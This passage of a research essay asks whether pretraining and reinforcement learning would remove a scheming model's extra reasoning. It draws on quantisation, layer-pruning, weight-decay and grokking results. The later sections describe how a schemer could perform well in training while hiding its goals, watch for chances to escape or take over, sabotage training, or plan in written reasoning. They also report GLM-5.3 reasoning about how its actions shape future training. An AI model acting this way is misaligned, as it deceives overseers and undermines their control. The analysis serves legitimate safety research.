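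They confirmed the pattern in a 160-million-parameter model by decaying the learning rate at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens of training. The damage was about the same in all the resulting models. When they repeated the design of Kumar and colleagues with a cosine schedule, the damage grew with training length as before. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter one.

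Rounding damage rose slightly with training length even at a constant learning rate, but the learning-rate schedule had a larger effect. Curvature may explain why. In the 160-million-parameter model, curvature rose sharply as the learning rate fell, which agrees with Rofin and colleagues' account of why overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. K2-Horizon's larger models finished pretraining at their peak learning rate, so measuring them by rounding damage would probably make them look less fully trained than otherwise identical models whose learning rate had decayed.

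Some models remain useful when each weight is stored in very few bits. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reduces each weight to one of three values, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, in models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Smaller models degraded more than larger ones, and mixture-of-experts models degraded more than dense models with similar parameter counts. Results from dense models may therefore overstate how much precision the largest current models can lose.

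Coarse weights can also make a model do more computation. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that heavily rounded models often reached a correct intermediate answer but kept reasoning. Penalising 50 words and phrases typical of such hesitation shortened their reasoning by 12–23% and improved the balance between accuracy and computation. The same penalty shortened unrounded models' reasoning by 5.6–10%, so some of that reasoning also seems unnecessary, although this waste is in the text they generate, not inside a single pass through the network.

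### Removing layers

Deleting whole layers tests for spare computation more directly. Each transformer layer takes a running total of vectors as input and adds its output to that total, so removing a layer that adds little barely changes the next layer's input.

To choose which layers to cut, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each block of n consecutive layers. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, which was usually in the deeper part of the network. They then fine-tuned the model on at most 328 million tokens of web text to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut.

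Removing layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters barely changed their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, until the share of layers removed reached a threshold. Accuracy then dropped to the level of guessing. The threshold was 45–55% for Llama 2 models, about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen family.

Removing half of Llama 2's layers caused damage that the exam did not detect. Even after the repair, the loss on web text rose steadily as more layers were removed, with no flat stretch and no jump where the exam scores collapsed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell as soon as any layers were missing.

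Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned each pruned model on answers written by its intact version. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required a written answer.

Fine-tuning all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems didn't close the gap:

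| Model | GSM8K score, intact | Best score after removing 25% of layers and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

A damaged model has many chances to go wrong in a long, multi-step answer, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested a single step. They gave Llama 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle greatly reduced accuracy. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made it much worse at closing brackets it had opened in code.

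A few layers seemed nearly redundant, including some early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. Longer retraining might also restore more performance than these experiments did. But a model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score of its reference model. That model came from a different project with different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

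Later layers may do necessary work inefficiently. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed much of what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but still mattered for predicting the next token. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier positions in the text, predictions at later positions hardly changed.

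They conclude that the second half of the network mostly adjusts the probabilities for the current token and computes little that other calculations reuse. The model did not use more of its depth on harder problems. They also fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper network seemed to spread similar calculations over more layers instead of adding new ones at the end.

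Part of this inefficiency comes from how developers train the network. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models that gained layers during training made more use of their late layers than ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models did. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), models that used less of their depth by one measure tolerated the loss of more layers. That comparison covers only eight models, and the relation was weaker when tolerance was measured as a share of each model's depth.

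These results suggest that pretraining can leave layers wastefully arranged as long as each one lowers the loss a little, but they don't show that it can leave in place a calculation that contributes nothing. Gromov and colleagues suspected that overtrained models have less redundancy and are harder to prune, but did not test this.

### How much a parameter can store

A network can use every layer and still have room to store more facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the total storage of small transformers by training them on random strings. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options, so it carried 11 bits, and a 64-token string carried 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

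The amount of data a trained model has stored can be measured as the dataset's full size minus the bits still needed to encode the dataset with the model's help. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a 16-bit weight therefore store no retrievable data, which fits the evidence of spare precision.

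Storage capacity also limits how far weights can be rounded without losing information. A three-bit weight can hold at most three bits, so rounding a model that stores 3.5 bits per parameter to three-bit weights must destroy information. If a model still performs well on a test after such rounding, either it wasn't full or it held information that the test didn't require.

The figure of 3.6 depends on the task and the training method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to small transformers trained on random labels and gets 0.78. Each estimate is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data.

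At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate an irreducible loss of 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. At that rate, the model's 15 trillion training tokens contain about 39 trillion bits that no general rule could predict, more than 1,300 times what it could store.

A frontier model may still have unused storage when pretraining ends. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a model trained on 8 million random strings had filled little more than half of its capacity when training ended, after about 250 passes over the data. Filling the rest would have taken more passes. In ordinary pretraining, a model may see a rare fact only once or a few times, so it could fail to learn the fact even though it has room for it. Nobody has measured how much of a frontier model's storage is free, because the random-string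 method measures a model's maximum capacity and can't distinguish free storage from storage that holds general knowledge.

### How weight decay clears unused weights

Training can also remove things the network no longer uses, mainly through weight decay. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, and then adds the update based on past gradients. If a weight gets no gradient, only the multiplication remains. After t steps its value is

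θ(t) = θ(0) × (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ θ(0) × e^(−ηλt)

It falls to 1/e, or 37%, of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps. This timescale depends on the optimizer's settings, not the loss.

*K2-Horizon* gives both settings for each model. For the 32B model, 1/(0.00015 × 0.06) is about 111,000 steps:

| Model | Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Timescale (steps) | Pretraining steps | Share of an unused weight left |
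|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 56,000 | 1,100,000 | Under a millionth |
| 36B-A4B | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 42,000 | 1,100,000 | Under a millionth |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 0.06 | 111,000 | 1,100,000 | 0.005% |
| 375B-A23B | 0.00014 | 0.073 | 98,000 | 450,000 | 1% |

The last column covers a weight that was unused from the first step. The learning rate in these runs stayed at its peak after a short warm-up, so the simple formula applies almost throughout. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the timescale lengthens when the learning rate decays. K2-Horizon's 0.9B model followed a cosine schedule, and its timescale grew from 12,500 steps to 125,000. Weights that become unused near the end of such a run shrink much more slowly.

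For the 375B model, one timescale is about 3.3 trillion tokens. A weight that stopped being used halfway through pretraining would have shrunk to about a tenth of its size by the end, while the model's loss was still falling. The output of a calculation that passes through two such weights in succession shrinks twice as fast, because it depends on their product. So unused parts of a network can disappear long before its loss converges.

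In practice, few weights get exactly zero gradient. AdamW rescales gradients by their typical size, so even very faint random gradients can produce updates of normal size. If a weight's gradients are pure noise, weight decay still erases its learned value over the same timescale, but random changes replace that value, so the weight doesn't go to zero. Under simple assumptions, the accumulated changes settle at a typical size of √(η/2λ), or about 0.035 for the 32B model.

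A weight needs very little useful gradient to withstand weight decay. To hold the weight steady, the average update must cancel the decay, so the average gradient divided by its typical size must equal λ times the weight. For a weight of 0.035 in the 32B model, where λ is 0.06, that ratio is about 0.002. A consistent gradient of 0.2% of the typical size can therefore preserve the weight, even if it is undetectable in any single batch.

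Weight decay removes a calculation only if that calculation has almost no consistent benefit for the loss and no other calculation uses its weights. If another one does, the gradient from that use maintains them. Decay also penalizes the size of weights rather than the number of operations, so it doesn't directly favor shorter calculations. This may be why it leaves Llama's later layers in place even though they use their depth inefficiently.

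### Redundant circuits in grokking experiments

The formula gives how fast a weight shrinks once nothing maintains it, but not how long a calculation takes to become unnecessary to the network. Experiments on grokking give some idea of that time. In grokking, a small network quickly fits its training examples but learns to handle new ones only much later.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of all possible sums, with the whole training set used at every step. It memorised the answers within about 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 or so, it built a second circuit (a set of weights that together carry out one calculation) that could work out any sum. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only between about steps 9,400 and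 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the timescale in that experiment was 1,000 steps. The final clean-up took about 4.6 timescales, and the memorising circuit survived for about 14 in total. It was still partly useful for most of that time, because the general circuit was not yet good enough to replace it. All of pretraining lasted 4.6 timescales for K2-Horizon's 375B model and 9.9 for the 32B model. If clean-up in a large model also took about 4.6 timescales, the 375B run would have had time for one clean-up, and only if it started at the first step.

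The comparison is loose because pretraining differs from these experiments in several ways. The small network answered its training examples almost perfectly before the clean-up, so by then they produced little gradient to maintain either circuit. A language model's loss never gets close to zero, so two overlapping circuits can both keep improving its predictions slightly, and the gradient then maintains both.

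The small network also saw the same examples thousands of times, which made memorising them useful. In a single pass over fresh text, memorising one batch rarely helps with the next, so a large memorising circuit is less likely to form. Weight decay in the addition experiment also shrank an unused weight by 0.1% per step, over 100 times as much as in the 32B run.

Morris and colleagues also use the word grokking for a change they saw when they trained separate models on ordinary text datasets of different sizes. With larger datasets, the models memorised more about individual passages until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, models trained on more text memorised less and predicted new text better. This shows that limited storage favours general patterns over memorised passages, but not how fast a single network discards a circuit it has already built.

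## Whether unfinished training can remove a schemer's extra computation

In the grokking experiments, weight decay removed a circuit only after a better one had made it redundant. A schemer's extra reasoning might survive because it raises the loss very little, or because the model's good performance depends on it. Whether pretraining can remove this reasoning depends on how much it raises the loss, and on whether small weight changes can replace it with something that raises the loss less.

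### How much extra reasoning a schemer needs

Carlsmith expects the three kinds of extra reasoning to take very different amounts of computation. Deciding to do well in training probably takes little. A capable model only has to infer that it will gain more by protecting its goals and waiting for power, and that good performance lets it do so. It might even store and reuse this conclusion.

Checking for a chance to escape or take over is harder, because the model has to keep doing it and the developers may be setting traps. Carlsmith compares the model to someone planning a coup in a police state whose officers constantly tempt people into crime. A model that checks too little may wait too long while humans improve their defences, but checking too much makes its work worse, which training penalises.

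Sabotage during training takes the most extra computation, because a saboteur can't simply rely on its memory of what it did, as an honest worker can. But a schemer can forgo sabotage and behave like any model that wants high reward until a clear opportunity comes along. While it waits, it is less dangerous and may even do safety research that makes a later takeover harder.

Carlsmith gives a number only for the decision to do well in training. The estimate assumes a 1,000-layer network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, where each step depends on the result of the one before. If the decision takes at least ten of these steps, and the model doesn't start its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available compute.

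Carlsmith compares the schemer's extra computation with a possible advantage in simplicity. Many different goals would motivate scheming, so training could select a simple one that takes fewer parameters to represent. Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The extra computation, at 0.1%, is a thousand times larger as a percentage. The two percentages measure different resources, but Carlsmith concludes that the speed disadvantage probably matters more.

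Carlsmith acknowledges that the estimate is very rough. It allows about ten steps per layer, so ten steps would take up one of Llama 3 405B's 126 layers, or about 0.8% of its depth. But each layer does many calculations in parallel, so the model could decide to scheme while it works on the task, using only a small part of each layer. A model with some form of memory could also avoid repeating the decision for every input. Carlsmith accepts that such small differences could easily be "in the noise" compared with other factors, including how early the developer stops training.

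### What 0.1% of a model costs in loss

The Chinchilla law can convert Carlsmith's percentage into nats of loss if we assume that wasting 0.1% of the compute is like losing 0.1% of the parameters. The two shares are comparable in a dense model because compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Carlsmith also points out that the extra reasoning may need dedicated weights. But the law describes networks built and trained at a smaller size, and nobody has tested whether it also describes a larger network in which some parameters are wasted.

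The loss due to limited size is A/N^α, so removing 0.1% of the parameters raises it by about α × 0.1% of itself:

cost = 0.001 × α × A/N^α

The increase in loss is about 0.00006 nats for Llama 3 8B and 0.000015 nats for the 405B model, using the refitted constants from the earlier headroom estimates.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wasting 0.1% of parameters (nats) | 0.00006 | 0.000015 |
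| Extra training tokens that would offset it | 0.5%, or 78 billion | 0.14%, or 21 billion |
| Headroom divided by the cost | about 520 | about 2,000 |

In this formula, the amount that wasted parameters add to the loss depends on the model's size but not on the number of training tokens. Stopping early therefore gives training less time to remove the waste, but doesn't reduce the loss it adds. If size and data interact as Videau and colleagues found, extra parameters become more valuable as the shortage of data eases, so the same wasted parameters would add more to a heavily overtrained model's loss than they did early in its run.

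Extra reasoning raises the loss only if it displaces computation that would have improved the model's predictions. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so it gains nothing by finishing a calculation early. Older versions of the speed argument assume a different setting. *Deception?*, for example, considers a "speed prior", a preference for programs that use less computation, and argues that this prior disfavours programs that spend some of their computation misbehaving. It suggests that limiting a program's average computation may work better than limiting its maximum, because a program could use spare computation on easy inputs to misbehave without exceeding the maximum.

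Ordinary pretraining limits only the maximum computation a network can run, through its fixed depth and width. Limiting the average is harder, according to a comment quoted in the discussion of *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti-deceptive*, because developers don't know how to make the amount of computation vary smoothly with the network's parameters, so an ordinary gradient can't reduce that amount.

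A more recent exchange took place under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which predicts an AI's motives from the behaviour that training reinforces. One reader argued that training can penalise a slow pattern of thought only if the slowness lowers the reward. The reply was that a transformer's depth strictly limits how many serial steps it can take, and that gradient descent might also have a built-in bias towards shorter chains of steps. If such a bias exists, the table understates the pressure on a schemer by an unknown amount.

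### Why training might leave the reasoning in place

Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for how far a model can fall short of its best performance without training correcting it. A firm with little slack fires anyone who brings in less profit than their colleagues, while a firm with a lot of slack lets employees take long lunches and work on pet projects. Carlsmith tentatively thinks that pretraining has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows it, and that developers could perhaps reduce slack by training for longer on more data. He leans towards wanting less slack, because it would make the model easier to predict.

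The table seems to suggest that pretraining stops with many larger improvements still to make. When Llama 3 405B stopped training, it had about 2,000 times as much loss left to remove as a schemer's extra reasoning would add. If training made the largest improvements first, the model would learn many facts and turns of phrase before training recovered the 0.1% of capacity that the extra reasoning wastes.

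Wasted parameters also raise the loss less in larger models, partly because the size term is about four times smaller for the 405B model than for the 8B one. The share of the network that a schemer needs might shrink as well. If the decision to scheme takes 8 million parameters whatever the size of the model, that is 0.1% of the 8B model but only 0.002% of the 405B model. It would raise the 405B model's loss by about 3 ten-millionths of a nat, 1/200 of the rise in the 8B model. Carlsmith's 0.1% could therefore be far too high for the largest networks.

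A schemer might also appear too late for pretraining to have much effect on it. To scheme, a model has to understand that it is in training, and it may not do so until it has been trained on a great deal of text. By then the learning rate may be low. A calculation that appeared in the last tenth of Llama 3 405B's run would have changed very little before the end, even under a consistent gradient. Training would have had more opportunity to remove such a calculation from K2-Horizon's largest model, which stayed at its peak learning rate until the end of its main pretraining phases.

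### How a small disadvantage can add up

Each training step changes all the weights together, so the model can become slightly less wasteful in one place while it learns new facts in another. Training doesn't make the largest improvements first, so how much the model could still improve when training stops is weak evidence about whether gradient descent has already removed a particular inefficiency.

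A tiny disadvantage does have to stand out from the noise in the gradient. Suppose that a single number s controls how strongly the extra reasoning runs, from 1 (fully on) to 0 (off). Turning it off lowers the loss by δ nats per token on average, but the effect varies from token to token with a standard deviation of σ. Over n tokens, the gradients on s add up to a consistent push of nδ, while their random parts add up to only about σ√n. The two are equal when

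n = (σ/δ)²

With more tokens than this, the consistent push is larger than the noise. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, that the slope stays constant, and that the gradient can reduce s directly. No published measurement gives σ for this kind of reasoning, so the table below uses two assumed values, 0.1 nats and a pessimistic 1 nat.

| Size of the extra reasoning | Model | Cost δ (nats) | Tokens needed if σ = 0.1 | Tokens needed if σ = 1 |
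|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of parameters | Llama 3 8B | 0.00006 | 2.8 million | 280 million |
| 0.1% of parameters | Llama 3 405B | 0.000015 | 42 million | 4.2 billion |
| 8 million parameters | Llama 3 405B | 0.0000003 | 110 billion | 11 trillion |

If the reasoning takes 0.1% of the parameters, a small part of a 15-trillion-token run is enough to distinguish the disadvantage from random gradient noise, even in the pessimistic case. On these assumptions, the disadvantage is detectable even though it is tiny compared with the headroom. Carlsmith's remark about noise covers the developer's choices about run length or model size as well as random gradients. Those choices can shift the loss by far more than 0.00006 nats, but they don't obscure the disadvantage's effect on the gradient within a run.

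The last row is much less favourable to the speed argument. If the reasoning needs only 8 million parameters and σ is 1 nat, the push would barely exceed the noise by the end of the whole run. A spread of 1 nat is probably too high for such a small calculation, since losing it would hardly affect most tokens. But the weights may also serve other purposes, and the gradients from those purposes add noise. This is one way larger gains elsewhere can still slow the removal of a small inefficiency. Because AdamW rescales gradients, a weight that also receives gradients from other learning responds more slowly to a weak push.

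Weight decay also limits how long small pushes can add up. For K2-Horizon's largest model, its timescale is about 3.3 trillion tokens, which is still almost 800 times the 4.2 billion tokens in the table but less than a third of the 11 trillion.

The speed argument should work best for small overtrained models. They have less capacity to spare, and a calculation of fixed size takes up more of the network. Most of Llama 3 8B's remaining reducible loss comes from its limited size, so freed parameters would clearly help reduce it. But small models are less likely to be capable of scheming. The pressure to remove such a calculation is weakest in the largest models, which are the main concern.

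### When good performance depends on the reasoning

A schemer's extra reasoning may be the reason it performs well, whereas the argument so far has treated that reasoning as waste that training could switch off. The model has a long-term goal, concludes that it should perform well for now to achieve it, and therefore tries to. If a small change to the weights weakens that conclusion but not the goal, the model may stop trying, and its loss could rise by far more than 0.00006 nats. *The behavioral selection model* explains why training might keep such a motive. Training reinforces whatever leads to good performance, including a motive that produces it only as a means to something else.

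Removing the reasoning then requires a replacement, such as a simple tendency to do the task well for its own sake. Gradient descent has to build that tendency in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. A toy example shows how much this can matter. Let s be the strength of the motivation that comes from scheming, and d the strength of a direct motivation to do the task. The model performs best when they add up to 1, and scheming carries a small cost c:

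L = (1 − s − d)² + c × s

The model starts with s close to 1 and d close to 0. If d is a single adjustable number, gradient descent with very small steps slowly replaces s with d in a time of about 2/c. Suppose instead that d works only when several parts of a circuit work together, so d is the product of their strengths, and each strength starts at 0.001.

| What the direct motivation requires | Time to replace the scheming |
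|---|---|
| One part | 2/c |
| Two parts multiplied | about 8/c |
| Three parts multiplied | about 1,000/c |

With three parts, the replacement takes 500 times as long, although the finished model is exactly as good. The gradient on each part is proportional to the product of the other two, which is a millionth at the start. If all the parts started at exactly zero, the replacement would never begin, and the model would keep scheming at nearly full strength forever. A real network has many more weights and a lot of noise, which may give training other ways to reach the better solution. But the example shows that training can fail to reach a better solution even when the gradient has no noise and the run is very long.

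Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* discusses the same obstacle to creating a schemer. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training on small batches.) In an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, training changes a model's goal from collecting gold coins in the current task to collecting them over all time, which turns the model into a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could make this change unless partly extending the goal already improved the reward. If this obstacle makes schemers harder to create, it may also make existing ones harder to remove.

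The obstacle may be smaller for removal, for two reasons. First, a capable model already represents the task and what counts as doing it well, so training might only need to connect existing parts. Second, a schemer that stores the conclusion "do well in training" has already built much of the replacement. As Carlsmith notes, gradient descent could fix that conclusion in place and discard the goals that first led to it. In the toy example, this would be like starting with the parts of d almost finished.

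Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, gives a similar reason to expect the extra reasoning to disappear. It defines a fitness-seeker as a model whose goal is high reward itself, or something else closely tied to whether training keeps the model's behaviour. A schemer also needs a rule to seek these things only while they serve its long-term goal. If the model never has reason to stop seeking them during training, the circuitry for that rule might "atrophy", leaving a fitness-seeker.

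Weight decay would be well suited to removing a schemer's extra computation, unless that computation shares weights with abilities the model needs. To check whether it has a chance to escape, a schemer has to understand its surroundings, notice inconsistencies and predict what people will do. These abilities also help it predict text, so weight decay would gradually remove only the parts of the computation specific to scheming.

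Removing the scheming also wouldn't make the model safe, because a fitness-seeker can still cheat on its tasks or try to seize control of its own reward. Redwood Research warns that if developers then train against the misbehaviour they see, they may produce a model whose motives are harder to detect, such as a schemer.

Much therefore depends on the order of events in training. Carlsmith describes one possibility in which a model with long-term goals appears first and is then "relentlessly ground down" into a reward-seeker because of its speed disadvantage. In another, a schemer appears early enough to lock itself in, and more training makes no difference. The sample estimate above supports the first outcome only if training can reach the reward-seeker gradually. Even a converged loss would not show which outcome occurred, since the toy model can stay almost still for a very long time near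 a solution that includes scheming.

### Goals that form after pretraining

All these estimates concern pretraining. It is unclear whether a model has long-term goals of its own during pretraining, even if it can describe and imitate agents that do. If such goals form only in later training, there is no schemer for pretraining to remove, and how far pretraining stops from convergence does not affect whether one survives. Carlsmith considers it possible for a model to become aware of its situation before its goals are settled, in which case scheming could begin as soon as a suitable goal appears.

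Reinforcement learning then supplies the pressure. Developers have the model produce answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait becomes more or less common in this process:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

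Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if training favours answers that show the trait. The second term covers changes in s for the same answer, which can happen if the trait is something inside the network, such as a pattern of activity.

Suppose that half of a model's answers involve scheming reasoning, and that one training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.01 and of the others by 0.99. The share with scheming reasoning rises from 50% to 50.5%. This happens whether the reasoning caused the higher scores or only occurred alongside whatever did. If the reasoning hurts performance, answers that include it will tend to score lower and it will become rarer, as the speed argument predicts. But if it makes the model try harder, the benefit can easily outweigh a penalty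 of 0.1%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The formula closely tracked this change over 100 training steps. Following hints was an easy way for a weak model to get more answers right, so the reward strengthened the habit. The experiment did not test for scheming, but it shows that reinforcement learning can quickly strengthen a trait that the reward does not directly measure.

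If every answer involves the same amount of scheming reasoning, s is constant and its covariance with anything is zero, so selecting some answers over others can't make the reasoning rarer. Only the formula's second term can, so the weight updates have to change what happens inside the network when it produces the same answer. In their experiment on internal traits, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which kept the second term at zero. Their results therefore don't show how strongly training would act on a schemer that reasons this way all the time.

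In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced another method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. According to the paper, discussion of the subject still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. This is true of the speed argument, since nobody has published a measurement of how much a schemer's reasoning reduces its performance.

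### Reasoning in written text

Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A schemer could do its extra reasoning there, and the limits on a single pass through the network would then matter much less. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and uses 100 of them to work out how to protect its goals, that is 1% of the reasoning, ten times the share in Carlsmith's estimate. The pretraining loss does not penalize those tokens.

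Reinforcement learning discourages the extra tokens only if the developer penalises length, or if the model runs out of room and gives a worse answer. Carlsmith suggests that developers could discourage them more strongly by putting models under time pressure, or could make models plan in text that humans can read. Such restrictions can also make a model less capable, which a developer in a competitive market may not accept. A schemer that plans in writing does risk having people or other models read its plans.

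The recent language model GLM-5.3 already writes down reasoning of a related kind. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considers how its actions might affect future training. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found this in transcripts of standard tests that didn't mention training or future models. In some cases the model reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do.

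This is not evidence that GLM-5.3 is a schemer. In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seems to be protecting goals it believes its developers want. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and pursue those goals afterwards. The finding also shows that a model can do this extra thinking unprompted after all the pressures of its training. It doesn't show how much computation the thinking took, or whether more training would have made it rarer.

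Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model had learned to reason at length about how its work would be graded. If they are right, the extra reasoning came from later training rather than pretraining, and how close the pretraining loss came to its limit made no direct difference.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Apollo Research and OpenAI had earlier used invented documents to teach a model what its grader favored and what some other authority, such as its users or the law, favored. They did this at different points in reinforcement learning to track whom the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after that training, and did not find the effect. The motives that reinforcement learning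 produces may therefore depend on the model and the details of its training.

A model's motives may still change after training ends. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model it defends leaves out how an AI's own reflection could change what it wants. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs with modest, selfish motives could develop shared long-term goals while in use, for example by passing information between copies. If the weights no longer change by then, no gradient acts on the extra reasoning, however much computation it uses.
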